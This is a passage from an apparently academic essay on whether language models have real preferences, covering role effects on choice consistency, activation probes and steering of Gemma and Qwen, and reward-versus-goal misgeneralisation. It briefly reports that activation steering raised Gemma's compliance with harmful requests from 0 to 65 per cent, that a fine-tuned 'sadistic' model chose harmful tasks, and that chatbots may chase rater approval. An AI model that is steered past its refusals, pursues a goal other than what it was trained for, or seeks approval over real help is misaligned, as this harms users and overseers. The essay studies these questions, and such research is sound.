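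This is why Andrews would test consistency only within a fixed role. But this requires a limit on what counts as a new role. If every prompt created one, no two choices would come from the same agent, so no set of choices could be inconsistent, just as no choice can violate the weak axiom once every option is labelled with its menu. One reasonable limit is to count two prompts as different roles only if they differ in who the model is supposed to be or whom it is acting for. Listing the same options in a different order wouldn't create a new role.

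A model's choices can depend as much on whom it is acting for as on the role it is playing. *LLM economicus?* (2024) reports that GPT-4 became less averse to losses when it played a teenager or a senior citizen, but its risk aversion did not change. Its choices shifted differently when it advised people of different ages instead of playing them. An adviser's choices may reflect what it thinks the client wants, so they are weak evidence of what it would choose for itself.

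A role may also affect how consistent the choices are. Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, had OpenAI's o1-mini divide 100 points between two products at varying prices, as a biotechnology expert, as an economist or with no expert role. Each version completed the 25-round task 100 times.

| Role | GARP violations | Average efficiency index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.916 |
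| None (second run) | 70 | 0.850 |
| Biotechnology expert | 88 | 0.127 |
| Economist | 100 | 0.298 |

Wen concludes that specialised agents are less rational. The evidence for this is the efficiency index, which fell sharply in both expert roles. The number of violations doesn't support it, since the model had more violations with no role than as a biotechnology expert, at least in the first run.

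An index as low as 0.127 suggests something other than careless choices. Suppose an agent has 100 points, faces prices of (1, 10) and then (10, 1), and always spends everything on the more expensive product. It buys 10 units each time, which would have cost only 10 points at the other prices, so its index is 0.1. This agent might be treating a high price as a sign of quality, in which case it would look inconsistent only because the observer described the options without their prices. It might also have misunderstood the task. We can't tell from Wen's averages which explanation is right.

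Caution is also needed because reported figures for GPT-3.5 differ and roles don't always reduce consistency. Wen gives an index of 0.873 for GPT-3.5 in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, where Andrews reports averages above 0.997. That study also found that assigning an age or gender had little effect on consistency.

Consistent choices within a role don't show that a preference belongs to the network. A model told that it adores cheese may choose tasks about cheese with perfect consistency, but this mainly shows that it follows the description. The network still has a role when the description is removed. On a sample of 200 tasks, telling Gemma "You are a helpful assistant" barely changed its utilities (correlation 0.975), presumably because its training had already taught it to play that role.

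### Finding a preference in the network's activity

Researchers can also look for whatever produces the choices. As a language model processes text, each layer of the network represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the activations are x, the weights are w and b is a constant, the probe's estimate of a task's utility is

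û = w·x + b.

With activations of (3, 1), weights of (2, −1) and a constant of 0, the estimate is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. Real models have thousands of activations per token.

To train their probes, the researchers had Gemma and a larger model, Qwen 3.5 122B, choose between pairs of tasks in random order, and fitted a utility to each task. They then gave each model one task at a time, recorded its activations at the end of the prompt, and found the weights that best predicted the utilities of 4,000 tasks. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and fitted utilities was 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. When they left out a task's whole topic, such as coding, from training, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

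The probe helps to separate a preference from position bias, because its estimate comes from a prompt containing only one task and so can't depend on the task's position in a list. But the probe might only recognise the kinds of task that the model tends to pick. To check this, the researchers trained a second probe on the output of a separate program that encodes a text's content. The second probe predicted the utilities less accurately than the first.

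They also kept the tasks fixed and changed the context. When they told the model in a prompt that it adored or hated something, such as cheese, the change in the probe's estimates had a correlation of about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices of tasks on that subject. In another test, they changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography so that the character loved or hated a particular activity. When they compared the two versions, the probe ranked the matching task first out of 50 in 36 of 40 cases for Gemma and 26 of 28 for Qwen.

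To test whether this pattern of activity affects choices, they altered it while Gemma was choosing between two tasks. They added a multiple of the probe's weights to the activations for one task's text and subtracted the same amount from the other's. At the strongest setting they report, Gemma chose the boosted task about 99 per cent of the time. Equally large changes in a random direction had no effect. They ran every pair in both orders, so position bias can't explain the result. The same methods had no comparable effect on Qwen, although the probe predicted Qwen's choices better. The causal evidence therefore comes from Gemma alone.

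### What carries over between characters

A probe trained on the default assistant also weakly predicted the cruel character's utilities, with a correlation of 0.24 (about 6 per cent of the variation). The assistant's own utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the cruel character's, so the probe must have picked up more than a list of what the assistant likes. The researchers trained a probe on each of the seven characters and tested it on the other six. In all 42 cases, the probe predicted the new character's utilities better than the utilities of the character it was trained on did.

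The probes also retained much that was specific to the character they were trained on. When the researchers trained a probe on one of the six prompted characters and applied it to another, its predictions had an average correlation of 0.67 with the first character's utilities and only 0.43 with the second's.

Altering Gemma's activity also changed its choices across characters. Using the weights from the default assistant, the researchers could shift how often the characters chose a task from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent on average. They could make the cruel character choose a harmless task over a harmful one, so the alteration doesn't simply make Gemma follow its character description more closely.

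The results were different for a character created by further training. The researchers trained a copy of Qwen to be sadistic, after which it chose the harmful task from a pair 78 per cent of the time. A probe trained on the default assistant didn't predict this copy's preferences (the correlation was −0.10), and a probe trained on the copy didn't predict the assistant's (0.05). But when characters were trained into Llama 3.1 8B, the assistant's probe did predict their preferences to some extent. Whether characters share a way of representing preferences may therefore depend on the model or on how developers create the character.

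Some writers think that a single hidden agent plays all the characters. If that agent resembled the default assistant, the probes' errors should lean towards the assistant's preferences more than towards any other character's. They leaned slightly more towards the mathematician's, which is evidence against a hidden assistant. But the test compared the errors with the preferences of only seven known characters, so it could have missed a hidden agent unlike any of them.

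### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe can find information that the network never uses. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a network that learned to play the board game Othello from lists of moves. Probes classified each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. But they point out that the activations might record only the moves, and a probe might have learned to work out the board from them. Researchers can test this by changing the activations and checking whether the network's moves change as expected.

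The experiment on Gemma passes a test of this kind, but it shows only that the activity can control a choice when researchers alter it, not that it normally does. The researchers also found several unrelated sets of weights that predict Gemma's preferences, so an observer couldn't identify any single pattern as the preference.

The pattern may also represent something broader than a preference. The same probe distinguished true statements from false ones, and strengthening the pattern throughout a conversation raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent. The network might have learned a general signal for which response suits the context, covering true answers, acceptable requests and tasks that fit the character. Such a signal would predict and control choices whether or not the model wanted anything, so these experiments don't fully distinguish it from a preference.

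Behavioural evidence could help narrow this down. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* considers classifying an internal state as a desire if it functions as a desire and not as a belief or an intention. It argues that the tools for finding such states are too fragile to settle the question without behavioural evidence. For Gemma, one could test whether strengthening the pattern for a task also makes the model work harder on that task or resist interruptions. If it changed only which task the model picked, calling the pattern a desire would be less plausible.

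### Comparing a preference with the training reward

Developers who train an agent by reinforcement learning know what they rewarded, so they can compare it with the goal that the agent's behaviour suggests. For example, Cullen and colleagues trained grid agents to choose evenly between short and long runs, and the agents moved towards an even split without reaching it.

Even a perfect match in training wouldn't show that the agent's goal is the reward. Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching a coin, and the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level. An agent that wants the coin and an agent that wants to reach the right-hand end will behave identically. Inverse reinforcement learning can't use behaviour on these levels to tell the two agents apart, even if the observer knows the planner.

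Moving the coin to the left-hand end helps show whether an agent wants the coin or wants to reach the right-hand end, but an agent that still goes right may want the coin and expect to find it there. Its next move is more informative, because an agent that wanted the coin should turn back when it finds nothing, while one that wanted to reach the right-hand end has no reason to go further.

The reward and the goal can differ because, as with the model rewarded for going left, training reinforces behaviour rather than a particular goal. Anything that scored well during training could have survived. The finished agent may never receive another reward, and it needn't represent the reward. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a similar case in which a network learned modular addition, where numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. At first it memorised the training examples, so it got them all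 right but did badly on new ones. With more training, it learned a general method. Before then, an observer couldn't have told from its perfect training score that it hadn't learned to add.

A chatbot trained on ratings of its answers could earn high ratings because it wants to help, because it wants approval, or because it has learned habits that raters like. These explanations predict similar behavior as long as the raters judge well. To tell them apart, an experimenter needs cases where the most helpful answer would get a poor rating.

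### Who or what has the preference?

How much an observer needs to know about the network depends on what a preference is. Interpretationists, in the tradition of Davidson and Lewis, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if they best explain its behaviour, whatever goes on inside it. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses a language agent, a program built around a language model, whose many conversations over a day gradually lead to a party. Unless the agent has the goal of holding a party, it is hard to explain how those conversations are connected or why the party happens.

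In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) apply interpretationism to models that introduce new names for new things. If the best explanation of this naming is that the model intends to refer to those things, an interpretationist has a reason to think the model has intentions.

Agents that write software may be a stronger case for preferences that belong to the model. Goldstein and Levinstein note that these agents break a large goal into smaller ones, test their work and revise the plan when it fails. But the user supplies the goal, and many agents start each session with no memory of the last. Goldstein and Levinstein consider instability the most serious problem, because small changes in a prompt can make a model behave as if it had different goals.

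The first of two possible replies they suggest is that each session creates a new agent with its own beliefs and desires. An agent asked to play chess wants to win and has no interest in the poetry the model wrote yesterday. This would change what most experiments measure. If a model picks task A in 24 of 30 separate sessions, the logit model treats the result as one agent's noisy preference. On this view, 24 of 30 agents chose A, and the fitted utility describes a population.

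The other reply is that the model has one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, which leads to different behaviour in different conversations. An experimenter could test this by keeping the tasks the same and changing what the user seems to want. But the test needs an independent way to tell what pleases the user. Otherwise the explanation would fit almost any behaviour, since whatever the model does in response to a prompt could count as pleasing the person who wrote it.

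Representationalists think a desire is an internal state that represents something and plays the right part in producing action, so a good explanation of behaviour isn't enough to establish one. Goldstein and Levinstein expect it to be easier to settle whether language models have desires in this sense than in the interpretationist sense, because researchers can examine the whole network. The results on Gemma give some evidence of such a state, which tracks how the model values a task and can change its choice. But if such states don't reliably guide behaviour across prompts, instability is a problem for representationalism too.

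Others doubt that language models want anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that a model's words would have literal meaning only if it had certain intentions, which it can't plausibly have. If they are right, a model that writes "I prefer A" hasn't reported a preference. Their argument threatens revealed preferences less, because answering "A" can lead the model to do task A even if the letter means nothing. But someone who thinks that models can't have the relevant intentions may well doubt that they have desires.

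*Do LLMs Have Desires?* suggests assuming that models lack desires until there is evidence that they have them, because models in the writing competition wrote no better for outcomes they preferred. When a reader mentioned a study in which models' reported motivation matched their choice of tasks, one of the researchers replied that a model's report of how much it likes a task may be a prediction of how well it will do it. That can't fully explain the results on Gemma, because telling a model that it adores cheese makes it more likely to choose to write about cheese but shouldn't make it much better at doing so.

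An interpretationist would attribute a preference to the network, the character or a single session, depending on which attribution explains the most. The observer has some freedom in choosing, but the attributions lead to different predictions. If Gemma dislikes romantic comedy, it should avoid such tasks whatever character it plays, whereas if the dislike belongs to its mathematician character, it should avoid them only under the mathematician prompt. The second attribution fits the evidence better. A preference of the network itself would have to persist across characters, including those that developers create by further training.
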